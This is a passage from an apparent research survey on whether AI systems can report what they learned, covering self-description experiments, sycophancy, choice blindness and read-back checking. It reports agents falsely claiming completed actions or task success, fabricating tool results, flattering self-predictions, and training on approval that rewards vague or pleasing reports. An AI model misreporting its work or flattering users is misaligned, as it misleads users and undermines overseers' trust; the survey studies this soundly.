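Agents that carry out longer tasks make similar claims. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' accounts of problems with AI agents, and 10.3% of them involved an agent misreporting its own actions. One user found that a file the agent had reported as updated was unchanged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they claimed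 success in just under half of cases. When they failed at telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, they claimed success in only 3%. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

Some false claims come from the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a setup in which a model could write its request for an action and its final answer in one response. The software accepted the answer and ended the task before the action ran, so the answer gave a result the model had only predicted. This accounted for 462 of the 469 runs in which commercial models gave a wrong result without using a tool. Similarly, "I've saved that" can be false if the model writes it before the software tries to save anything.

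### Can a model describe what training taught it?

When feedback changes a model's weights instead of a memory file, the model may still be able to describe the change. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky lotteries to safe ones, using examples of choices that never described the preference. When they asked the models about their attitude to such choices, the models answered "risk-seeking".

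Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. With the most extensive training, the models described themselves correctly in every answer about risky choices and 82% of answers about writing insecure code. In a game where the model had to get someone to say a secret word, it identified the word in about 70% of answers. But the questions revealed much of what the models were supposed to report. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has only two answers, and another question stated that the model had been trained to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries. An overseer who didn't already suspect a problem wouldn't know to ask about lotteries or code.

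In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a test that is harder to pass by guessing. They gave each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, five random preference weights. Macbeth might care a great deal about ceiling height and dislike natural light. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, used each model's choices in new cases to work out which weights it had learned, and then asked it to state them. The stated weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For copies without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses can't explain the result.

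At a correlation of 0.54, the stated weights account for less than a third of the variation in the learned weights, so the reports are far from reliable. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct statements of the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. This raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they cite for people describing their own choices.

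A model can also learn a preference well before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave the same task to Qwen3-32B and tested it at different stages of training. At an early stage, its choices already scored 0.82 for agreement with the characters' preferences, but its reports scored only 0.25 for agreement with its choices. Later these scores were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices, but their reports ended up with negative scores, so they tended to be the opposite of the choices.

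The researchers suggest that the difference depends on where the network stores the preference. A network processes text in a series of layers. During training, the learned preferences shifted to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put things into words may be able to use them. A 14-billion-parameter model gave much better reports when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

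The reports were worst while the lesson was still new, which is a problem for anyone who wants a report after every piece of feedback. Letting the model reason before it answered seemed to avoid most of this early drop in quality, though the evidence comes from only one training run.

### Self-descriptions that would fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, reach a much less encouraging conclusion. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations on behaviors such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to pushback, then asked each model to predict its own rates. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in a range of exam subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

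In the important comparison, the researchers changed only the subject of the question, asking what capable AI agents in general would do instead of what "you" would do. If a model has special knowledge of itself, the "you" question should predict its behaviour better. The table shows that it did not, and also includes the earlier result for invented characters.

| What the model had to describe | Correlation with its behaviour | Comparison |
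|---|---|---|
| Random weights it had just learned (Plunkett and colleagues) | 0.50 to 0.54 | −0.01 to 0.10 for copies without the training |
| Its tendencies, given a description of the situation (Blandfort and Pawar) | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Its tendencies, given the exact test questions (Blandfort and Pawar) | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

Each model's predictions from the exact questions also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The models didn't all behave alike, though. In some evaluations of agents, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so each model had plenty of distinctive behaviour to predict.

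Asking models about "you" consistently made their answers more flattering. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Newer and larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

### How far do the results conflict?

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the experiments on risky choices and invented characters, researchers taught a model one lesson and then asked it about exactly that subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies left by the whole of a model's training, and to score well the model had to identify the situations in which those tendencies would be stronger. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

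The studies differ more on whether training models to report accurately helps in general. Plunkett and colleagues found that this training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, raising the correlations from 0.46 and 0.40 to about 0.70. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour and found no broad transfer between evaluations. But the preferences in Plunkett and colleagues' study still concerned choices between two options with five attributes, so the skill may not extend beyond the kind of task a model practised. Blandfort and Pawar also noticed that the training changed the behaviour the models were learning to describe, so a model's self-description partly matched how it had behaved before training.

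Researchers also disagree about what a correct report shows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the "risk-seeking" answers as evidence that models can access their own internal workings. Plunkett and colleagues leave open a simpler explanation, that training a model to take risks also makes it more likely to describe itself as a risk-taker, without any introspection. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce nearly all of the self-description by adding one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, which is compatible with this simpler explanation.

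Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical of two other kinds of evidence. In one, models predict labels that researchers derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well. In the other, models detect when researchers have altered the models' internal activity. Open models often gave the same answer when researchers used a leading prompt instead of altering that activity, which suggests the models were noticing something unusual rather than observing their own state.

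A model's report can be correct and still become wrong after further feedback. If the report and the behaviour it describes depend on different parts of the network, the feedback could change one but not the other. To look for this separation, Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of a model contributed to its choices and which to its reports. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two sets of parts scored an average of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. Scores for the two groups of models overlapped too much to tell from a score whether any single model's report was accurate.

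Everyday feedback falls between the two kinds of experiment. It teaches a particular preference, as the invented characters' choices did, but usually with far fewer than 50 examples. People's preferences also aren't random, so an assistant with no insight into what it learned can say "you like clear, well-organised answers" and usually be right. It will be wrong mainly about users with unusual wishes, who most need a report.

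### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even mistaken ones. According to the history in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Sharma and colleagues (2023) studied five assistants for answers that matched users' views, gave in to them on facts or repeated their mistakes. They also found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Since developers train assistants on such preferences, this became the usual explanation for sycophancy.

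In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each copy. The finished models agreed with a user's stated opinion 92–94% of the time. They scored 74–87% on a test of whether a model protects the user's self-image, for example by accepting a doubtful premise. They switched from correct answers to wrong ones 43–68% of the time under increasingly forceful objections.

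Models that had only learned to follow instructions from example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the others. The models are small, and results for the largest assistants could differ. Still, this is good evidence that approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, or even the main one in these models. It doesn't rule out approval as a cause, because the GPT-4o update used user ratings in a way these models' training did not.

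Sycophancy is a particular problem for reports because people naturally check a report by questioning the assistant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers across seven tasks when asked only "are you sure?" If a user asks this about an accurate report, the assistant may withdraw it and apologise, while the inference stays in its memory or weights. The user would then think they had corrected a mistake when they had only changed the report.

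### When approval becomes a reward

*Sycophantic confirmation* could develop even in a system that began with honest reports. Suppose an overseer approves or rejects each report, and developers treat approval as a sign of a good report and train the system to earn it. The overseer can't see what the system learned, so they approve reports that sound right to them. Training then favours an inaccurate report whenever it sounds better than an accurate one.

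Suppose a writing assistant learns from edits whether its user wants shorter or more formal drafts, and it misreads 20 of every 100 edits. If it reports exactly what it learned, the user approves 95% of the reports when the inference is right and 10% when it is wrong. Over 100 edits, the user approves 78 reports and catches 18 of the 20 mistakes. The assistant could instead say "You care about good writing" every time, or repeat the user's own words, whatever it had learned. If the user approved 95% of either kind of report, the assistant would get 95 approvals.

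Another way to judge a report is to show it to a reader and ask them to predict whether the assistant's next draft will be shorter or more formal. We'll assume the reader is right 90% of the time if the report matches what the assistant learned, 10% if it describes the opposite, and 50% if it gives no clue.

| What the assistant reports | Share the user approves | Share of drafts the reader predicts |
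|---|---|---|
| What it learned | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Something vague | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| What the user wants to hear | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Rewarding reports for approval ranks the accurate one lowest. It also counts the 18 caught mistakes as failures, even though reporting is meant to catch them.

Understanding the user better would win the assistant more approval for its accurate reports. But in this example, halving its mistakes would raise their approval rate only to 87%, still below the rate for vague reports. Learning to be vague is also much easier than learning to understand people better.

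A stronger objection is that users may reject vague reports. If they approved fewer than 78% of them, the accurate report would score higher, so the argument depends on how demanding users are. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that they are very demanding. In the Deezer and film studies, people's ratings of descriptions of their own taste were only weakly related to how well those descriptions predicted their choices. However, neither system was trained on those ratings. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o shows that approval can change how a model talks to users in general, but its effect on reports of learning is still a prediction.

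### Keeping approval out of training

The obvious remedy is not to reward reports when users approve them. A system can still learn from the user's reply, as long as it treats the reply as evidence about what the user wants and not about how to write reports. When a user changes "you love action films" to "you're indifferent", the system should update its preference model but not the part that writes the reports. The system that Wojtowicz and colleagues built works like this, because fixed rules turn its numbers into statements.

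The separation is harder to maintain in a chat assistant, where the same model learns, reports and talks to the user. If developers train on ratings of whole conversations, a report that annoys the user lowers the rating. Yang and colleagues' results also mean that a model may be inclined to please before anyone has approved any of its reports. Removing the reward for pleasing reports stops training from strengthening that inclination but doesn't remove it.

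### Reporting from the stored state

Software can report what an assistant saved without relying on the model's account. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a memory tool in which Claude requests each memory operation and the developer's application carries it out. The application can therefore detect whether the operation succeeded, and could show the user the exact text it stored. The ChatGPT users' complaints suggest reading the entry back from storage before telling the user it was saved.

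When the model writes the report itself, clear instructions help a good deal. Tang and colleagues told their models to call the memory tool if they meant to remember something, and never to claim they had remembered it without a confirmed call. With the memory tool available, this cut false claims and unsupported promises from 28.8% of replies to 3.6%, mostly because the models admitted what they couldn't do. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) made a tool fail every time and found that 14.1% of the models' replies were dishonest, for example because they gave a value the tool hadn't returned. Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered reduced this to 0.87%.

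Asking another model to judge a system's account is a poor substitute for checking the stored record. Advani asked five language models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and confident closing words such as "successfully" swayed them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, no model exceeded 0.65, while a simple program that counted words reached 0.83.

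Reporting from storage works best when learning already produces text. A stored entry doesn't show whether the assistant will act on it, and Feng and colleagues found that assistants often don't. When the lesson is in the weights, there is no stored text to report, and the closest equivalent is an adapter trained to describe weight changes.

### Scoring reports against behaviour

In the writing assistant example, the accurate report was the one that best predicted the next draft. Developers could likewise reward reports by how well they predict the system's later behavior. Plunkett and colleagues' training is similar, although they had chosen the weights themselves and could use them as the correct answers. With real feedback, nobody knows the correct weights, but developers could use a model's later choices to estimate what it had learned, as the researchers did in their tests.

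A report should also predict the assistant's behaviour better than a generic one would. If "this user wants clear answers" predicts it equally well, the report adds nothing. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with AI agents in general is a test of this kind, and most of the positive correlations they found failed it or a similar one.

As with the robot carrying coffee past a laptop, the test needs situations where different lessons lead to different behaviour, such as a message to a friend after a run of formal drafts for work. Developers also have to repeat the test after training a model to report, since that training can change its behaviour. A high score shows only that the system has described itself accurately. In the example, an accurate report of a misread edit scores as well as an accurate report of a correctly read one, so the user still has to judge whether the system read the edit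 correctly.

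## Do people notice when the reported inference is wrong?

When a system accurately reports a wrong inference, people often miss the error, or notice it and say nothing. In experiments and on air traffic radio, the people who could correct errors leave between about 40% and more than 90% of them uncorrected. The share depends on what people are checking and how easy it is to object.

### Does it help to see the learner's reasons?

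A learner can report its conclusion alone or with its reasons, and the reasons ought to make a mistake easier to see. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* with a model that was learning to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The model selected the cases where its predictions were least certain, and 36 online workers labelled them using details such as age, education and occupation. Twelve workers saw only those details. Another 12 also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was right. The remaining 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five details that had influenced it most.

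Each person labelled 20 cases for an early model, which had seen two examples and was right 50–55% of the time. They labelled another 20 for a later model, which had learned from 200 correct labels. Both models retrained after every answer.

Seeing the model's reasons made people's trust follow its quality. People who saw them rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the later one at 2.99. Seeing only predictions didn't have this effect. People who saw neither and had no knowledge of AI trusted the model exceptionally highly. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' simulated teachers overestimated a robot when they couldn't see its guesses.

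But seeing the reasons did not produce a better model. Each cell below gives the figure for the early model, then the figure for the later one.

| What people saw | Their labels that were correct | Their labels that matched the model's prediction | Model's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case only | 66.7%, 54.2% | 55.0%, 47.9% | 67.0%, 80.4% |
| The case and the prediction | 62.1%, 58.8% | 58.3%, 55.8% | 64.2%, 80.8% |
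| The case, the prediction and the reasons | 63.3%, 55.0% | 62.9%, 60.0% | 64.0%, 80.3% |

The averages don't show that the effect of reasons depended on how good people were at the task. Everyone had first practised on 20 cases with the answers supplied. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing reasons as well made people who had done well in practice more accurate at labelling. It made people who had done badly less accurate and more likely to agree with a wrong prediction. Ghai and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, meaning that a plausible explanation of the model's reasoning drew people towards its answer when they knew too little to dispute it.

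The evidence for anchoring is weak. The study split 12 people by skill into groups of about six, and its result for wrong agreement only just reached significance (p = 0.05) among many tests. Ghai and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made people rely too heavily on a system, but also a study in which showing the system's prediction made people's labels more accurate. We also can't conclude much from the lack of harm to the model, because 20 more labels could hardly change a model that had already learned from 200.

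Showing people reasons prompted objections they might not otherwise have raised. Those who saw only predictions commented mostly on the person's job, while those who saw the bar chart also questioned the weight given to other features, as in "Too much weight put into being married". They usually commented on one feature that looked odd and didn't mention the rest, so a learner shouldn't take silence about a feature as approval of it.

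### Choice blindness

Research on *choice blindness* suggests that people often don't notice a wrong statement about what they prefer, even though they know more about their own preferences than about strangers' incomes. Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for the option you rejected.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then sometimes used sleight of hand to show them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People objected to 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version in Singapore, found a similar rate of 16.9%.

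People also miss reversals of their moral views, which presumably matter more to them than a stranger's face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave a survey to 160 people in a park, then asked them to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden paper slip had reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to want it permitted. In 47% of cases, people either corrected the reversal or claimed to have noticed it once the researchers explained the trick. Still, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. People missed 31% of the reversals even among answers they had marked at the extreme end of the scale.

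Errors in single answers can also add up to a wrong overall picture. Shortly before a Swedish election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered an average of 6.8 of the 12 political answers given by each of 113 voters (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). The voters corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter then added up the scores in front of them. For 92% of the voters, the total favoured the political bloc they had opposed, and all of them accepted it as their own. A chat assistant's user could likewise approve a few wrong statements and then approve a summary built from them.

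A wrong report might even change the views of the person it describes. The Swedish voters' intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false result on a 100 mm scale, compared with 1.7 mm for voters whose answers were not altered. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, and in the Singapore study the effect on preferences lasted minutes but not days. So a single wrong report probably does little lasting damage to someone's views. These experiments don't cover an assistant that repeats the same error every week.

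### A test with AI preference data

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on the kind of feedback that trains chat assistants. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of their choices, a new page presented an answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. For each worker, four of these pages showed the answer they had rejected. People objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

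In one case, a worker chose an answer about how people came to associate the planet Venus, the "morning star", with the Devil. The next page instead showed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

The swaps were hard to catch because the page showed only one of the two answers and the workers had no personal stake in either. Many of the original choices were probably weak, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But real feedback on chatbots is often just as casual, so the result is a warning about asking paid annotators to confirm what a system inferred from their choices.

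### Missed, or noticed and not mentioned?

People who don't object may still have noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two computerised experiments, one with 41 people choosing between colour photographs and one with 23 choosing between faces. People had five seconds to look at the swapped picture before explaining their choice. They reported 56% of the swaps in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

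Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. People identified about two-thirds of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened more at the swapped pictures, a sign of surprise, whether or not they reported the swap. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

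This is good evidence that choice blindness is partly reluctance to speak up, at least with memorable pictures. In the photograph experiment, people rarely picked out pairs that hadn't been swapped, so guessing can't explain the result. But with faces, they identified only 29% of the unreported swaps. In Wu's study too, some of the workers' justifications matched their original answers, and 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps.

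As Wu points out, an unreported error does the same damage to the training data whether or not the person noticed it. But the design of the report should depend on whether they noticed. Showing the original feedback beside the inference would help people who have forgotten what they chose. People who notice the error but blame themselves need an easy way to object and a reason to think the system could be at fault.

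Detection rates from choice blindness experiments, in which researchers covertly swap people's choices, are only a rough guide to how often people would notice a wrong inference. People should object more often to an open report than to a covert swap, because the report prompts them to look for mistakes. But a real misreading is usually subtler than a reversed choice. If someone picked an action comedy for the jokes, "You love action films" is half right, which makes it easy to accept.

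In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were also less likely to report a swap when they had been unsure of their choice. So a learning system gets the least help when the person's preference was weakest, which is often when the feedback was most ambiguous.

### When checking is part of the job

Pilots repeat an instruction over the radio so that the air traffic controller can hear whether they understood it. This practice is called *read-back*, and controllers know they are supposed to check it for errors. The pilot is like the learning system, and the controller is like its overseer.

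*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American facilities. About 1% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers failed to correct 40% of those errors. Errors were somewhat more common after longer instructions. Pilots fully read back only 60% of messages, so controllers had nothing to check in some of the others.

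Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, cite a later study with much worse figures: 6% of read-backs were wrong, and 92% of those errors went uncorrected. A difference in method may explain the gap. Most read-backs differ from the instruction in some way, and controllers have to decide which differences matter. In one exchange at New York's JFK airport, a pilot changed the order of an instruction and left out a right turn. The controller let it pass, possibly because the pilot's route made the turn obvious. A study that counted every such difference as an error would overstate how often controllers miss errors.

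Air traffic controllers checking a pilot's reply have an easier task than users checking a learner's report. Controllers gave the instruction seconds earlier, know exactly what it meant, and can expect a correct reply to use nearly the same words. A user who reads "You prefer concise, structured answers" has to decide whether it correctly describes a preference they never put into words. Users are therefore unlikely to catch a larger share of errors than controllers do.

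Routine makes errors harder to notice. According to Wings Magazine, an air traffic controller who gives the same clearance 15 or 20 times an hour may begin to expect a correct reply and miss a wrong one. The same could happen to the user of an accurate assistant, who would approve dozens of correct reports before seeing a wrong one. But people become more alert after they have seen mistakes. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people caught 35% of the first alterations to their ratings and 47% of the third.

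Missed read-back errors rarely cause an incident. Chen and colleagues estimate one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 missed errors. They assume one wrong read-back per hour on each tower frequency, day and night, which probably overstates the number of errors and so understates the danger of each. The figure may be low mainly because read-back isn't the only safeguard. Some pilots misspeak but do the right thing, and controllers keep watching the aircraft. A false entry in an assistant's memory may have no such second check.

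A listener can repeat an instruction perfectly without understanding it. A patient who can repeat "two tablets a day" may still mistakenly plan to take both at breakfast. In medicine, clinicians check for this with *teach-back*, in which patients explain in their own words what they are going to do. The equivalent for a learning system is to state what it will do differently next time, instead of repeating the user's remark.

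### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose a learner makes 100 inferences, 10 of them wrong, and its overseer mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones. On average, the overseer approves 85.5 of the 90 right inferences, plus any of the 10 wrong ones they fail to catch.

| Wrong inferences the overseer catches | Wrong inferences approved | Share of approved inferences that are wrong | Share of rejected inferences that are wrong |
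|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in Cardosi and colleagues' recordings | 4 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 50% | 5 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 8 | 8.6% | 31% |
| 9%, as in Wu's study | 9.1 | 9.6% | 17% |

Without any checking, 10% of the statements would be wrong. An overseer who catches half the errors nearly halves that rate, while one who catches a fifth barely changes it. The second overseer has approved 93 or 94 statements and may feel they have checked the system thoroughly, so false reassurance can arise without any dishonesty by the system. In the film study, people preferred edited summaries that predicted their choices no better, which may be a mild example of this.

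Rejections are even less reliable than approvals. When the overseer catches a fifth of the errors, more than two-thirds of the inferences they reject are correct. The share of mistaken rejections grows as the learner improves. If only 2% of its inferences were wrong and the overseer caught half of those, five out of six rejections would be mistaken. A learner that reversed its conclusion after every rejection would then introduce more errors than it fixed.

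The learner should therefore treat each answer as evidence and update its belief by Bayes' rule, as it does after a choice. Suppose the kitchen robot gives a probability of 0.44 to the statement "You want the cup low", and the user agrees when the robot says it. If users approve a right statement 95% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, the probability rises to 0.60. If they approve wrong statements 80% of the time, it rises only to 0.48. In that second case, a robot that took the user's "yes" as proof would stop asking while it was still about as likely to be wrong as right.

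A rating can tell the learner more than a yes or no. Ghai and colleagues had people rate the model's reasons, and they gave higher ratings when the prediction was right. When people rejected a prediction, they also tended to rate its reasons higher if the model had been correct, though this result was marginal (p = 0.10). If someone rejects a prediction but rates its reasons highly, that may be a sign that the learner should ask again before changing anything.

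Developers may not notice wrong confirmations in the training data either. Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a large preference dataset, and the reward model's accuracy on a standard test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When half the labels were reversed, leaving them with no information, the reward model was useless for picking better answers, but the scores it gave its picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%. This is worrying because Grassi and colleagues found that people object least when they are unsure.

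### Getting people to catch more errors

Warning people that something may be wrong seems to have a limited effect. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested warnings on 119 people, each of whom saw two altered versions of their own decisions. The warnings led people to notice the alterations sooner but not more often. Overall, people caught 19% of the alterations immediately and 61% by the end, mostly in hindsight. Catching an error sooner is still useful if the learner would act on it in the meantime.

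Making the source seem less reliable may work better. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete et al., 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter appeared less competent. This fits the explanation that people often notice an error but assume it is their own. A report that began "I may have misread this" might have a similar effect, though the experiments used human experimenters, not machines.

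Software could do some of the checking. Chen and colleagues propose a system that transcribes what the controller and the pilot say, compares the two, and alerts the controller to any mismatch they haven't corrected. The system can do this because it has a record of the instruction. A chat assistant's software can compare a report with what the assistant stored, but it has no record of what the user meant.

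A language model standing in for the user would have its own weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to choose between answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected this false statement when their reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time in that case, but 51.7% of the time when its first reply contained only the choice. When Wu instead told models that the other answer was much better, the typical model gave up its choice 91% of the time. Newer models may give in less often, but they would still be guessing what the user wanted.

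Ghai and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce anchoring but didn't test either. People could make their own judgement before seeing the model's, or they could see only part of its reasoning. Basu and colleagues' driving study offers some indirect support for the first, since people were asked to name the deciding feature without a suggestion from the car.

The learner can also predict what the person will want in a new case. This relies less on memory, because the person only has to know what they want now. Such predictions made people's estimates more accurate for some of the rules in Huang and colleagues' sorting study. But people still have to be able to judge the new case, and many of the people who labelled incomes could not do that well.

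A system could avoid swaying the person by recording its prediction and revealing it only after they choose. It could then count its errors by comparing each prediction with the actual choice, even if the person never objected.

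## How much work does reporting add, and when is it worth it?

Reports add work for the user, who has to read each one and decide whether it is right. If reports are too long or too frequent, that work can outweigh the mistakes they prevent, and people may stop reading them.

### How much detail can people use?

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that showing people a learner's reward function lets them teach more efficiently, because they know where the gaps are. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function. People understood less and had to work harder when the function had more features. Stating the reward information directly helped people understand it at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of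 it raised their workload.

Grouping features was a good compromise. A robot with ten features might say "I'm putting safety ahead of speed" instead of listing ten weights. Except for direct statements, these *abstractions* helped people understand the reward function best, and they lowered workload when the function was complex. Later experiments in *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents were involved. The results suggested the same trade-off and showed that the groupings have to suit the task and the user.

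An explanation can also fail to help because it leaves out too much. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 124 people tried to understand a program that played a simple strategy game. Some saw maps of what the program was attending to, bars showing the rewards it predicted, or both. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than people who saw no explanation.

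An explanation can save work if it tells people what they need to know, as the sentence naming an uncertain feature did in Merker and colleagues' follow-up study. In earlier research, explanations sometimes lowered workload, sometimes raised it (as for Ghai and colleagues' annotators) and sometimes made little difference.

### The information bottleneck

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to calculate how much detail to include. They used the *information bottleneck*, a method of compressing data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else:

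$$\max_Z \; I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

$X$ is the full set of details, $Y$ is the reward and $Z$ is the explanation. The explanation's *informativeness*, $I(Y;Z)$, is the number of bits it gives about the reward. Its *complexity*, $I(X;Z)$, is the number of bits it keeps about the details. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for each bit of complexity.

Suppose a cleaning robot has inferred how much its owner wants each of eight rooms cleaned, on a scale from 0 to 10. Downstairs, two rooms score 10 and two score 8. Upstairs, two score 2 and two score 0. Each pair has one room on the east side of the house and one on the west.

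| What the robot reports | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for the whole house | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| One average for the east side, one for the west | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| One average for downstairs, one for upstairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One score for each pair of rooms | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A separate score for every room | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The formula favours one score for each pair when $\beta$ is 0.5 and a single average when $\beta$ is above 1. But informativeness penalises confusing a 10 with an 8 as much as confusing it with a 0. Sanneman and colleagues therefore measured *distortion*, the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the explanation. By this measure, the owner learns nearly everything from the averages for upstairs and downstairs, and nothing useful from the averages for east and west, which take as much effort to read.

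The researchers tested this with two online tasks, each with usable data from 45 people. The reward depended on the squares of a five-by-five grid in one task and on colours in the other. People saw heat maps that divided the squares or colours into between one and eight groups. Some maps grouped them by reward, while others used something less relevant, such as the columns of the grid. People then ranked features by importance, chose the best path and rated their workload.

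| Task | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, gradually changing rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23* |
| Colours, gradually changing rewards | −0.47 | Weak* | 0.24* |
| Colours, rewards in steps | −0.40 | Weak* | 0.18* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Lower distortion consistently went with better rankings. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but significant in both tasks once the researchers combined the two versions and allowed for differences between people. In the grid task, each extra bit added about 34 points to a workload score that started at 80.

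In the colour task, workload started at 156. The difference from the grid task is larger than two extra bits would make in the grid. One likely reason is that the grid's heat map covered the squares people had to cross, while in the colour task they had to read the map separately and then apply it. The tasks differed in other ways, but it seems sensible to put a report next to the behaviour it describes.

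A designer could use these results to set an acceptable workload, then look for the least distorted explanation within that limit. The method needs the exact reward function and a problem small enough to compute, so it suits a household robot with a few features better than a chat assistant. The participants also hadn't taught the system anything, so the results don't include the extra work an overseer has in comparing the report with what they meant.

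### Asking constantly or waiting for an invitation

How often a learner interrupts also matters. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people use paper shapes to teach a robot called Simon simple concepts, such as a "house" made of a pink triangle above a square. In one mode, Simon asked nothing. In another, it asked for a particular example after every lesson. In a third, it asked only if the last example had taught it nothing or if few useful examples remained. In the fourth, it asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

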